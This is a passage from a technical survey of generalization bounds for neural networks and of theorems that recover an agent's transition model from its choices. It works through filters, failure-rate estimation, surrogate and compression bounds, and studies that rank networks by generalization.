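|p̂ − p| ≤ 1/(2(N+1)(1−2δ)) + δp(1−p)/(1−2δ).

The first term comes from the spacing of the N + 1 possible estimates. The second term does not shrink as N grows, because δ lets the agent misjudge the odds p/(1−p) by a factor of 1 − δ at any N. For p = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.037 at N = 100 and never falls below 0.031. Once δ reaches 0.4, the bound is above 1/2 for every N, so it is vacuous for p = 1/2. The two inequalities behind the bound still constrain p. With N = 100 and δ = 0.4, if the agent switches at 50, p must lie between 0.37 and 0.63.

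For a fixed δ, the error with the goals in Theorem 1 shrinks as N grows, but a low δ is harder to achieve on those goals than on the probe goals of Lu and colleagues. Suppose N is 100 and an agent's table lists 0.53 for a transition whose true probability p is 0.5. The agent's failure rate is 0.55 on the goals in Theorem 1 and 0.09 on the probe goals. A tester who knows these rates and applies the exact inequalities can place p between 0.50 and 0.56 with either set of goals. The probe goals mainly make it easier for an imperfect agent to qualify with a small δ.

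### The filter and what passes it

Theorem 3.2 applies only to transitions on which the agent has a low failure rate, so Lu and colleagues use a filter to find them. They query the agent about each r in turn and compute the limits on p that its answers would imply for a chosen δ. They certify the transition if the true p lies between those limits and the agent switched its choice at some point. The filter uses only the agent's first move, so it tests what the agent chooses but not whether it could carry out those choices.

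The filter therefore needs the true transition probability p as an input. Lu and colleagues reply that a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements can often supply it, and that only the filter uses it, while the estimate p̂ comes from behaviour alone. But someone who knows p can subtract it from p̂, so they don't need a bound on the difference. The filter does identify the transitions on which the agent's choices fit the real environment.

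In the experiment, ten agents each took 4,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then planned with the resulting table. Lu and colleagues applied the filter to 100 randomly chosen transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. The table below shows how many passed and how far two bounds exceeded the measured error for those transitions.

| δ | N | Transitions certified | Gap, Theorem 3.2 | Gap, Theorem 1 |
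|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 26.0% | 0.0124 | 0.0977 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.3% | 0.0035 | 0.0531 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 3.2% | 0.0016 | 0.0268 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 29.2% | 0.0159 | 0.0485 |
| 0.15 | 100 | 40.2% | 0.0275 | 0.0461 |
| 0.15 | 400 | 35.0% | 0.0249 | 0.0170 |

At δ = 0.15, Theorem 1 gives the tighter bound from N = 300 onwards, because the second term of Theorem 3.2 stays fixed.

The earlier comparison at N = 100 and δ = 0.01, which gave 5.31% for Theorem 1 and 0.67% for Theorem 3.2, needs correcting. The main text presents 5.31% as a bound, but in the appendix it is the gap between the bound and the measured error, and the corresponding gap for Theorem 3.2 is 0.35%. If the appendix is right, the measured error was about 0.32% and the bound from Theorem 1 was about 5.6%.

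The comparison also confuses goal depth with attempts. For 100 attempts and δ = 0.01, the bound in Theorem 1 is at most 5.03%, its value at p = 1/2, so neither 5.3% nor 5.6% is possible. Values that large arise if 100 is the goal depth in the formula, which corresponds to about 50 attempts. The probe goals with 100 attempts have depth 201, where the bound is about 4.0%, or six times 0.67%, not eight.

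The remaining difference comes mostly from Chebyshev's inequality. Little of it comes from localization, since both formulas use the filter's δ. If a tester evaluates the inequalities for Theorem 1's own goals exactly, with N = 100 and δ = 0.01, and takes the midpoint of the resulting range as the estimate, the error is at most about 0.5 percentage points, slightly better than the bound from Theorem 3.2. Localization helps by providing a usable δ. In the similar experiment by Richens and colleagues, the worst-case failure rate was 1, so Theorem 1 gave no bound.

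The share of transitions that pass is about what chance would produce. In 4,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 40 times, so for a transition with p = 0.2 its estimate is typically off by about 0.06. With δ = 0.01, a transition passes only if the estimate is within roughly 0.02 of the truth at N = 25, 0.007 at N = 100 and 0.003 at N = 400. Estimates from 40 tries fall that close about 26%, 8% and 4% of the time, and the shares in the table are 26.0%, 7.3% and 3.2%. The certified transitions are therefore probably the ones the agent estimated accurately by chance, and their measured error is small because the filter rejects every transition with a larger error.

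Results from a larger, Atari-based environment with 100 states are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues report a mean error of 0.053 at N = 100 and δ = 0.01, but Theorem 3.2 bounds the error of any certified transition by 0.0076. The reported error also rises with N, although it should fall. They do not explain the discrepancy.

In a final test of what the map is good for, Lu and colleagues ran the filter with N = 100 and δ = 0.1 in a maze with 625 positions. They placed a key and a door where the route used mostly certified transitions, and a pen and paper where it used mostly uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but on the way to the pen and paper it kept walking into walls and got stuck in loops. On the paper's conference page, they describe the method as a practical way to map where an agent can be trusted. Two tasks, with objects placed according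 to the filter's results, illustrate this use but test it only weakly.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Lu and colleagues hope to develop a filter that works without the true probabilities. Their own Theorem 3.3 shows one obstacle. Suppose that an agent's failure rate exceeds γ on every goal in some set, and that an observer wrongly assumes it to be at most δ, where δ is smaller than γ. The observer can then explain the agent's behaviour with a different environment, in which the agent really is that competent. This environment can differ from the true one in some transition probability by more than

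(γ−δ)P\* / ((2−δ)n),

where P\* is the best achievable success probability and n is the maximum goal depth. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, P\* = 0.8 and n = 100, the difference is only about 0.0017. The proof takes for granted that such an environment exists, and its main step covers only goals that are settled within n steps. The probe goals give the agent unlimited time to return for the next attempt.

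Lu and colleagues also cite Theorem 3.3 as evidence that the 1/N term in Theorem 3.2 is the best possible. But Theorem 3.3 is about agents that fail, whereas Theorem 3.2 is about transitions on which the agent does well. In the earlier example with runs of successes and failures, p could be located far more precisely than 1/N for a flawless agent.

An agent that plans perfectly with a wrong table makes the same choices as an agent that plans perfectly in an environment where that table is true. We cannot tell the two apart by asking about their choices, so any filter that certifies accuracy must use some information from the environment itself.

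### Splitting the goals

Data-dependent priors suggest that a small part of this information might be enough. A tester could split the goals into two sets, use the first to select transitions, and use the second to test only those transitions.

The tester could select transitions by checking whether the agent's answers are consistent. It would compute an estimate q for each transition from the agent's answers to the goals of Lu and colleagues. It would then use q to predict the agent's answers to a different family of goals, such as a run of successes against a run of failures, and keep the transitions for which the predictions are right. This requires only the agent's first moves. It finds transitions for which the agent's behaviour fits a single probability, whether or not that probability is correct.

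In the test, the agent attempts fresh goals and the tester records whether each attempt succeeds. Two attempts per transition are enough. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Since the attempts are independent, the expected value of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) is (p − q)². Averaging this product over many selected transitions therefore estimates the mean squared error of the agent's model on them, even though no single p is known. The product always lies in an interval of length at most 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, with 10,000 pairs of attempts and 95% confidence, the true mean squared error is at most 0.012 above the measured one. If the agent's estimates were all exact, this would typically certify a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.11. An inequality that uses the variance of the products would lower this to about 0.06 if p is typically near 0.2.

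The outcomes must be fresh because a transition can pass the filter by chance. Suppose a tester instead runs the filter with an estimate of p from 40 tries, as many as the agent had, and passes the transitions on which this estimate lies within 0.007 of the agent's. Both estimates can be wrong in the same direction. For p = 0.2, the agent's mean error on the passed transitions is still about 0.036, compared with 0.050 on all transitions, but the tester would report an error of at most 0.007. Repeating the measurement with new attempts reveals the larger error, just as testing on held-out pictures reveals that a classifier fits its training set by chance.

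Splitting would remove the need for the true probabilities and the bias from selecting and testing with the same outcomes. But the guarantee would cover only the average over the selected transitions, so a single one could still be badly wrong, and the transitions left out would have no guarantee. Splitting also would not give the agent's failure rate δ, which requires the best achievable success probability. The tester would also need an environment in which the agent can safely repeat the same action many times.

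In this procedure, the theorem would only justify reading q off the agent's choices, and the accuracy guarantee would come entirely from the recorded outcomes. Data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds have the same weakness when the KL term is close to zero, because the held-out examples then provide nearly all of the guarantee.

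## Putting measured quantities into the bound

Many bounds use a worst-case value for a quantity that a researcher could measure on the actual network or agent. The measured value is often much lower, which makes the bound tighter. But a measurement is an estimate from a sample, and using it carelessly can make the bound false.

### Two conditions for a valid plug-in

A plug-in is a measured value that replaces an assumed or worst-case one. It needs its own margin of error, and the chance that this margin fails lowers the confidence of the whole bound. If two measured values each have a 1% chance of lying outside their margins, a bound that uses both has up to a 2% chance of failing.

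The researcher must also account for any choice made after seeing the measurements. Suppose someone measures 20 candidate quantities, computes a 95% upper limit for each, and uses the lowest. If the measurements are independent, the chance that at least one limit is too low can be as high as 64%. Computing each limit at 99.75% confidence keeps that chance to at most 5%, and in a bound with a ln(1/η) term it adds only ln 20, or about 3, to the numerator. Dziugaite and Roy made a similar correction for tuning the variance of their prior.

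Quantities measured on the training data are also subject to selection, because training selected the network for its behaviour on those examples. One such quantity is noise resilience, meaning how little random noise in a network's weights changes its output. The PAC-Bayes bounds of Dziugaite and Roy apply only to a network with noise added. The guarantee carries over to the original network on examples where the two behave alike, but the noise may change the output less on training examples than on new ones.

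Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, solved this by proving that the resilience itself generalizes. If certain conditions that make a network resilient hold on the training data, they also hold on most new data, up to a PAC-Bayes-style term. The resulting guarantee applies to the original network and avoids the product of all the weight matrices' norms, which grows exponentially with depth in earlier bounds.

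Nagarajan and Kolter's conditions for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, require that the units' inputs not be too close to zero on the training data. Otherwise slight noise could switch a unit on or off. They attribute the main drawback of their bound to these particular conditions, and think the general method could do better with different ones.

### A certified stand-in and a measured disagreement

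A simpler way to reach the original network is to compare it with another one. Whenever the target network gets a picture wrong, either a second network, the surrogate, gets it wrong too, or the two give different answers. Therefore

true error of target ≤ true error of surrogate + rate of disagreement.

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound the surrogate's error with one of the methods from earlier sections, and measure the disagreement on pictures that neither network trained on, which don't need labels. Each part holds with probability at least 1 − η, so their sum bounds the target's error with probability at least 1 − 2η. The target can be any network, trained in any way.

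Their targets had test errors of 0.50% on MNIST and 5.84% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the bounds for three kinds of surrogate.

| Surrogate | MNIST, surrogate's bound | MNIST, target's bound | CIFAR-10, surrogate's bound | CIFAR-10, target's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed network | 2.45% | 3.45% | 20.15% | 35.06% |
| Randomized network (PAC-Bayes) | 2.28% | 4.83% | 14.04% | 28.13% |
| Network trained on a random subset | – | 1.79% | – | 17.36% |

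On the same CIFAR-10 network, a bound based on the size of the weights came to about 10^21 percent. The new bounds are still loose on CIFAR-10 because they count many errors twice. The compressed surrogate had a test error of 14.95% and the target had 5.84%, so the two must disagree on at least 9.11% of images, mostly ones the surrogate gets wrong. The bound adds this disagreement to the surrogate's error, so even with unlimited data it could not fall below 14.95 + 9.11 ≈ 24%.

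The best surrogate is also the simplest. It is an ordinary network trained on a random part of the data, with a bound computed from its errors on the rest. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure the disagreement between the surrogate and the target. With labels for those images, counting the target's errors on them would give a bound of about 6.5%. The method is therefore most useful where labels are expensive and unlabelled data are plentiful.

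In these experiments, Bazinet and colleagues chose the surrogate without looking at the disagreement. In another experiment, they trained it to imitate the target on the same unlabelled Amazon reviews used to measure the disagreement. The measured disagreement is then too low, so the bound must hold for all possible surrogates at once, and the surrogate's description length enters it twice. With a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, the bound for DistilBERT, a small language model, was 0.059 against a measured value of 0.012. For GPT-2 it was 0.152 against 0.010, so the correction took up most of the possible range.

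Disagreement can also be useful when no surrogate has a good bound. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of both language models to 4 bits. These versions were still too large for a nonvacuous compression bound, but by measuring disagreement, the researchers showed that rounding changed the true error by at most about 2 points.

### Counting active features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, put measurements of a model's internal activity into their bound. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activations at one layer of a language model by combining a few features from a large dictionary. For GPT-2, the dictionary has 24,576 features, and the autoencoder uses at most 64 at a time.

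They first ran GPT-2 on calibration text and collected the 24,399 features that became active at least once. Then, on 70,000 other sequences of 32 tokens each, they replaced GPT-2's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, using only those features, and measured the loss.

| Part of the bound | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Measured loss with the restricted approximation | 7.37 |
| Measured difference in loss between GPT-2 and its approximation | 0.22 |
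| Penalty for text that activates features outside the pool | 0.20 |
| Price for choosing the pool | 6.96 |
| Margin for the measured difference | 0.09 |
| Total | 14.84 |

Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, so the bound is only just nonvacuous. Almost half of it comes from the term for choosing the pool, which is much larger than it needs to be. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use (eD/P)^P as an upper limit on the number of possible pools of P features out of D, and its logarithm here is about 24,575. But choosing 24,399 features out of 24,576 is the same as choosing 177 to leave out, and the logarithm of the exact number of ways to do that is about 1,046. With the exact count, the term falls from 6.96 to 1.44 bits and the whole bound falls to about 9.3.

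The bound can omit this term, which accounts for picking the best pool on the evaluation text, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal took their pool from separate calibration text. Since they fixed the pool before the evaluation, there was only one candidate, and the bound would be about 8 bits.

The penalty for features outside the pool has the opposite problem. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that such features occur 1.2% of the time and used this figure without a margin because the margin would be very small. It is indeed only about 0.08 bits, but strictly the bound holds only if it is included. They also had to measure the rate on new text, since it is zero by construction on the calibration text. With about a sixth as much calibration text, the rate on new text was 33%, and the bound rose to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous.

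Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that testing GPT-2 directly on held-out text would give a tighter guarantee. From their figures, that guarantee would be about 7.7 bits. They prefer the indirect approach because it links the guarantee to the model's internal structure.

### Why sampling cannot give a worst-case failure rate

The failure rate δ in Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues is the agent's largest failure rate over all goals, and no sample of goals can put an upper limit on it. If an agent is flawless on 1,000 goals drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of goals. But for 20 states, 5 actions and N = 50, the proof uses 100,000 goals. 0.3% of these is 300 goals, and the agent could have a failure rate of 1 on any of them.

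The average failure rate, by contrast, can be estimated from a random sample of goals. Every failure rate lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average over all goals can exceed the sample average. This margin depends on the sample size, not on the number of goals in the class. With 1,000 sampled goals and 95% confidence, it is √(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039.

The average can also be far lower than the worst case. The agent with a single wrong entry in its table has a worst-case failure rate of 0.97 at N = 100, but its average over all transitions and all values of k is about 0.00004.

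But a bound proved for the worst-case failure rate is not valid for an average. For example, an agent that knows nothing about its environment could open with "at most k successes" for every transition and every k. Suppose there are 20 states and each action has five equally likely next states. The agent is always right about the 15 impossible next states, and with N = 100 it is right about the other five whenever k is at least 20. Its average failure rate is 0.044. With δ = 0.044, Theorem 1's formula would limit the error for a transition with p = 0.2 to 0.041, but the estimate recovered from this agent is zero, so the true error is 0.2.

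### Nayebi's theorem for average failure rates

Nayebi proved a theorem whose premise is stated in terms of the average over every combination of state, action, next state and k, weighted equally. The theorem uses the same either-or goals as Theorem 1 and allows agents that choose their first move at random.

The starting point is a lemma about a single bet. Suppose the better option succeeds with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w. Its failure rate is then

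δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For example, if the options succeed with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and the agent tosses a fair coin, it succeeds half the time instead of three quarters of the time. Its failure rate is 1/3, as the formula gives for m = 1/4 and w = 1/2.

The lemma also works in reverse. When m is at least some threshold γ between 0 and 1/2, the agent picks the worse option with probability at most δ/c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). When m is close to zero, a low failure rate does not constrain the choice, as in Cifuentes's theorem for randomizing agents.

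To estimate p, Nayebi adds up the agent's probability of opening with "more than k successes" over all k from 0 to N. For a flawless agent, this sum is the median of X, the number of successes in N attempts. Subtracting 1/2 and dividing by N gives p̂, with any negative value set to zero.

Each wrong choice moves the sum by at most 1, so the proof has to limit the number of wrong choices. For values of k where the two options are close (m below γ), it assumes that every choice is wrong. Chebyshev's inequality shows that there are at most 2t_γ√(Np(1−p)) + 2 such values, where t_γ = √((1+2γ)/(1−2γ)). For all other values of k, the lemma limits the wrong choices through the failure rate. Averaging over all transitions gives

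average |p̂ − p| ≤ 2t_γ × average √(p(1−p)/N) + δ̄/c(γ) + O(1/N),

where δ̄ is the average failure rate. The steps of the proof put the last term at about 3.5/N.

Once δ̄ is known, the inequality holds with certainty for every γ, so a tester can choose the best γ after measuring δ̄ without any correction. A larger γ shrinks the δ̄ term and enlarges the t_γ term. Raising γ from 0.25 to 0.45 increases c from 0.67 to 0.95 and t_γ from 1.7 to 4.4.

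Unlike in Theorem 1, the part of the bound that comes from the failure rate doesn't shrink as N grows. Since c(γ) is below 1, the bound on the average error is always larger than the average failure rate.

### The 20-state environment

With 20 states, the all-zero table has an average error of 0.05. Nayebi's bound can beat this table only if δ̄/c(γ) is below 0.05, so δ̄ must be below c(γ)/20. At γ = 1/4 that limit is 0.033, however large N is.

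The table recovered from the agent that always bets "rarely" is all zeros. The agent's average failure rate is 0.044 at N = 100 and approaches 0.05 as N grows. A tester therefore has only a small margin for distinguishing a failure rate of 0.033 from the rate below 0.05 that an agent can achieve without any knowledge.

If the tester uses Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of 1,000 goals is too small to give a nonvacuous bound. Even if the agent made no mistakes, the tester could only conclude that δ̄ is at most 0.039. The failure-rate term would then be 0.058, which is already vacuous.

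Inverting kl, as Langford recommends for classifiers that rarely err, limits δ̄ to 0.003 instead of 0.039 when there are no mistakes on 1,000 goals. If the measured average is 0.01, the limit is about 0.02.

With δ̄ = 0.02, the failure-rate term is 0.03, which leaves 0.02 for the other two terms. If each action has five equally likely results, the formula requires about 600 attempts per goal. Most of this comes from Chebyshev's inequality and the 3.5/N allowance. With N = 100 and p = 0.2, both options have success probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75 for only six values of k, but the proof allows for 15. Counting them exactly reduces the requirement to about 100 attempts.

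The requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of states grows, if the number of possible results per action stays the same. The all-zero table's error, the failure rate that Nayebi's bound can tolerate, and the failure rate of the agent that always bets "rarely" all shrink like 1/|S|. The last two columns below show how many goals a tester must sample at γ = 1/4 and 95% confidence, assuming the agent makes no mistakes and ignoring terms that depend on N.

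| States | Error of the all-zero table | δ̄ must be below | Goals needed, Hoeffding | Goals needed, inverting kl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.033 | 1,350 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0067 | 34,000 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00067 | 3.4 million | 4,500 |

Most of the difficulty comes from averaging over impossible transitions, which are easy to bet on. If the tester knew which five next states were possible and drew goals only about those, the all-zero table's error would be 0.2 and δ̄ would only have to be below 0.133. The agent that always bets "rarely" would still not pass, because its average failure rate would be about 0.17.

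### Measuring failure requires knowing the best possible success

So far, the calculation has assumed that the tester can compute the failure rate on each sampled goal. If the agent achieves an either-or goal about N attempts with probability V, its failure rate is

δ = 1 − V / max{ P(X ≤ k), P(X > k) },

and both probabilities in the denominator depend on p, the number that the tester wants to learn. Suppose an agent achieves a goal 60% of the time. If no policy can do better, it is flawless. If the best policy achieves the goal 95% of the time, the failure rate is 0.37. The agent's record alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

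Richens and colleagues could calculate failure rates because they had generated the environment, and Lu and colleagues' filter takes the true p as an input. Comparing the agent with the best other agent available gives only a lower limit on δ, whereas the theorem needs an upper limit. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and its strongest rival 55% of the time. The measured shortfall is 9%, but if the best possible policy succeeds 90% of the time, the failure rate is 44%.

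The probability of failing, 1 − V, is a safe substitute for δ, because no success probability exceeds 1 and so δ can't be larger than 1 − V. On these goals the substitute is only slightly larger than δ, because for most values of k one option is nearly certain to succeed. In the environment with five equally likely results and N = 100, a flawless agent fails on only 0.8% of goals on average, and the agent that always bets "rarely" fails on about 5%.

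A tester could therefore draw 1,000 goals, have the agent attempt each once, and count the failures. If there were eight, as one would expect from a flawless agent, δ̄ would be at most about 0.014 with 95% confidence. With the exact count of close values of k, the bound on the average error would then be about 0.04, which is lower than the all-zero table's error, and the tester would not need to know p.

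But 1,000 goals with 100 attempts each produce 100,000 recorded transitions, or about 1,000 for each action in each state. Estimating the transition probabilities by counting outcomes gives an average error of about 0.0025, 16 times smaller than the bound. So a tester who can measure the failure rate this way again has little need for the theorem.

### Why a published success rate cannot serve as δ

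Developers and evaluators publish many success rates for AI agents that one might put into the bound. METR, which evaluates AI models, summarizes an agent's ability by its time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time humans typically take on tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities in AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

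With δ = 0.5 and N = 100, the bound in Theorem 1 would be at most 0.07 for every transition. But a 50% success rate does not justify setting δ = 0.5, because the theorem requires a failure rate of at most 0.5 on every goal, and a time horizon describes an average over tasks. An agent that completes half the tasks and always fails the others has a 50% success rate and, if those others are achievable, a worst-case failure rate of 1.

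A 50% success rate on a set of tasks is valid as an average, but it makes Nayebi's bound uninformative. No policy succeeds more than 100% of the time, so the agent's average failure rate relative to the best policy is at most 0.5. The bound would then exceed 0.5, which is a weaker guarantee than guessing 1/2 for every transition probability gives.

An average success rate on METR's tasks would cover the wrong goals for Nayebi's theorem, which needs bets about how often a particular action leads to a particular next state. These are largely software tasks, and success on them need not depend on any particular transition probability. Human working time also does not translate into N, because a task that takes a person a whole day might contain thousands of steps with predictable results and only a few uncertain ones.

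The time horizon also compares the agent with people instead of with the best possible policy, and its value depends on how long those people took. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exactly known. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the time horizon is better suited to tracking progress than to supplying a value for a bound.

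## Whether tight generalization bounds explain generalization

The methods described so far make bounds smaller. Many of the researchers who developed them also wanted to understand why a network that can memorize random labels does well on new data when trained on true labels. A small bound need not explain this, and researchers disagree about whether today's tight bounds do.

### Four tests of a bound

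Part of the disagreement comes from asking different things of a bound. We can separate four tests.

- The bound is valid. It holds with the stated confidence.
- The bound beats the baseline, so it is not vacuous.
- The bound ranks systems correctly. Among several networks, the ones with lower bounds generalize better, and the bound gets this right without using errors on held-out data.
- The bound names a cause. It attributes a low error to some property, such as small weights, and if someone changes that property, the error changes as the bound predicts.

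A held-out test easily meets the criteria of validity and informativeness. For the CIFAR-10 network in the first section, it bounded the error at about 15.5%, against a baseline of 90%. But the same calculation works for a decision tree or a person labelling the pictures, without referring to the weights, the training or the pictures. It also orders networks correctly, but only by measuring what a theory should predict. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call it "a post hoc measurement that provides little insight". Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, place it at the opposite extreme from the VC dimension, which ignores the data and gets the effects of width and depth wrong. The result of a held-out test depends on every detail of the data and the weights. They think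 a satisfactory theory must lie between these extremes.

According to *Calibrating your confidence* (2026), the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data, so tightness alone would be a poor reason to study bounds that don't rely on held-out data. The main reasons to study them are to rank models by how well they generalize and to identify what causes generalization.

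### The case for compressibility

Lotfi and colleagues make the strongest claim that bounds explain generalization. They argue that compressibility alone can explain many of the ways networks generalize, and support this by changing the data or the network and checking whether the compression bound moves in the right direction.

One experiment compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, with a fully connected network. Both had 500,000 weights. Convolutional networks do much better on pictures, and on CIFAR-10 the convolutional network also took fewer bits to describe and had a lower bound on its error. Shuffling the pixels meant the filters could no longer exploit the relation between neighbouring pixels. The convolutional network lost its advantage in accuracy, and its bound rose above that of the fully connected network. When the labels were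 shuffled, both bounds were 100%.

Lotfi and colleagues found the same agreement for networks designed to treat rotated pictures alike, which were more compressible and had better bounds on rotated digits. Starting from weights trained on another dataset also lowered the bounds, as it usually lowers the error in practice. They also tested a popular explanation for generalization, the randomness of training on small batches of data. Training on the whole dataset at every step gave almost the same bounds as training on small batches (11.2% versus 11.6% on MNIST and 75.3% versus 74.7% on CIFAR-10), so they concluded that this randomness is not needed to understand why networks generalize.

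A compression bound also provides information that a held-out test doesn't. If a short file reproduces most of the training labels, the labels must have structure that the network's architecture can express briefly. MNIST has 60,000 training labels, which take about 199,000 bits to list. The compressed MNIST network takes about 3,000 bits, and its size and bound suggest that it mislabels roughly 4% of the training images. Correcting those errors takes about 22,000 more bits, so the network and corrections together take about an eighth as many bits as the list of labels. Lotfi and colleagues point out that bounds with data-dependent priors provide no such compression, because they leave out the bits needed to describe the prior. Those bounds don't explain how training on the first part of the data produced a good network.

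Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on that paper, argues more broadly in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that simpler models share two surprising behaviors of neural networks. Both kinds of model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well, and their test error can fall again as they grow past the size needed to fit the data. Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes and counting bounds with unequal priors already account for these behaviors. On this view, a learner can choose from an enormous class of functions and still generalize, as long as it is biased toward simple functions that fit the data. It can memorize random labels when nothing simpler fits and still find a simple rule when there is one, so the random-label experiment is no longer a puzzle.

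Lotfi and colleagues admit that their bounds favour small networks, although larger ones tend to generalize better. The LLaMA2 bounds reported earlier have the same defect. Lotfi and colleagues also acknowledge that they show only that compressible networks generalize, and do not claim the converse.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Several groups have tested whether bounds correctly rank networks by how well they generalize. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, with three values for each. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations, always stopping at the same training loss. With repetitions and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They computed 40 measures for each network, many of them taken from generalization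 bounds, and compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by generalization gap.

Jiang and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. But a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would have a correlation of 0.36, because depth had a large effect on the generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the correlations over the seven settings. The depth measure's average is only 0.11.

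| Measure | Correlation, all pairs | Average, one setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from the product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with a simple normal prior | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm, a measure of weight size | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random error of about 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

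The spectral-norm bound put more than three quarters of the pairs in the wrong order. The best measure in the table, sharpness, put about 74% of pairs in the right order. Sharpness is high if a small change to the weights in the worst direction pushes the training error above 10%.

A measure can rank models well by their generalization gap without affecting the gap, because a common cause can affect both. A smaller batch size, for example, might both reduce sharpness and improve generalization. To test for this, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much information each measure still gave about the gap once any two of the settings were known. On a scale from 0 to 1, sharpness scored 0.054, and the true gap with a random error of 5 points scored 0.050. Sharpness therefore carries some information of its own, but only about as much as a very noisy measurement of the gap.

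Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging. They argued that a theory is only as strong as its weakest prediction, so they looked for the worst case. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, training ten networks for each setting, and discarded pairs whose difference in generalization could have been noise. This left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width, since all the networks were so large that width hardly affected generalization. In total they made 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

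Each of the 24 measures had at least one change of settings for which it predicted the wrong direction every time. Most measures predicted the effect of more training data, and measures based on weight size did best when the learning rate changed. Some PAC-Bayes measures were right about many changes of depth. One of them did well when depth increased from three to four, but was always wrong when it increased from four to five.

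The worst case over so many comparisons is a harsh standard, and Dziugaite and colleagues use it mainly to find where a measure stops working. But average results also differ between studies. For changes of depth on CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found measures that did well, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none much better than chance. The two groups trained different kinds of networks, and most of the networks in Jiang and colleagues' earlier study used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

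### Changing the supposed cause

We can show without any experiment that some measures are not causes of good generalization. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that picks the smallest weights that separate two classes with a fixed margin. One valid bound on its error is proportional to the length of the weight vector. Doubling all the weights after training doubles the quantity in the bound but leaves every decision, and therefore the true error, unchanged. A short weight vector results from how the data and the training rule interact, and it predicts low error only if nobody changes the weights after training.

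Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found the same weakness in deep networks. They trained a 50-layer network on pictures of clothing with two optimizers and two learning rates. These choices made little difference to the test error, but the path norm was around 100,000 with one optimizer and near 0.1 with the other at the same learning rate. Lowering the second optimizer's learning rate raised the path norm to between 100,000 and a million. They also proved that for certain networks, two different training schedules produce identical predictions at every step while the weights grow to very different sizes. Any bound that depends on the size of the weights therefore differs between the two schedules, even though the predictions are the same.

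Zhang and Louis also criticize the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. They found that as they added data, the compressed network's training error rose until it was close to the test error, while its description length hardly changed. An ordinary network makes almost no training errors, so they argue that the bound is tight because compression damages the network, and that it reflects the quality of the compression more than it explains why the original network generalizes.

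The criticism of the training error is convincing. The compressed ImageNet network discussed earlier gets about three quarters of its training images wrong, so its bound can hardly explain why a network that gets nearly all of them right does well on new ones. The flat description length is weaker evidence, because the length can change only a little for a given number of adjustable parameters, whatever the data. But Lotfi and colleagues choose the number of parameters that gives the lowest bound for each dataset, so harder data can lead to a longer description.

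Researchers can also test whether compressibility explains generalization by restricting it directly. When Lotfi and colleagues limited GPT-2 to weight changes with a short description, its validation loss more than doubled. This does not refute the theory, which predicts a smaller gap between training loss and loss on new data but does not predict the loss itself. But it means the compression methods available so far do not explain the ordinary GPT-2's good performance. Lotfi and colleagues think they are probably far from the limits of compression, and that better methods might find short descriptions of large networks too.

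### A classifier for which uniform convergence fails

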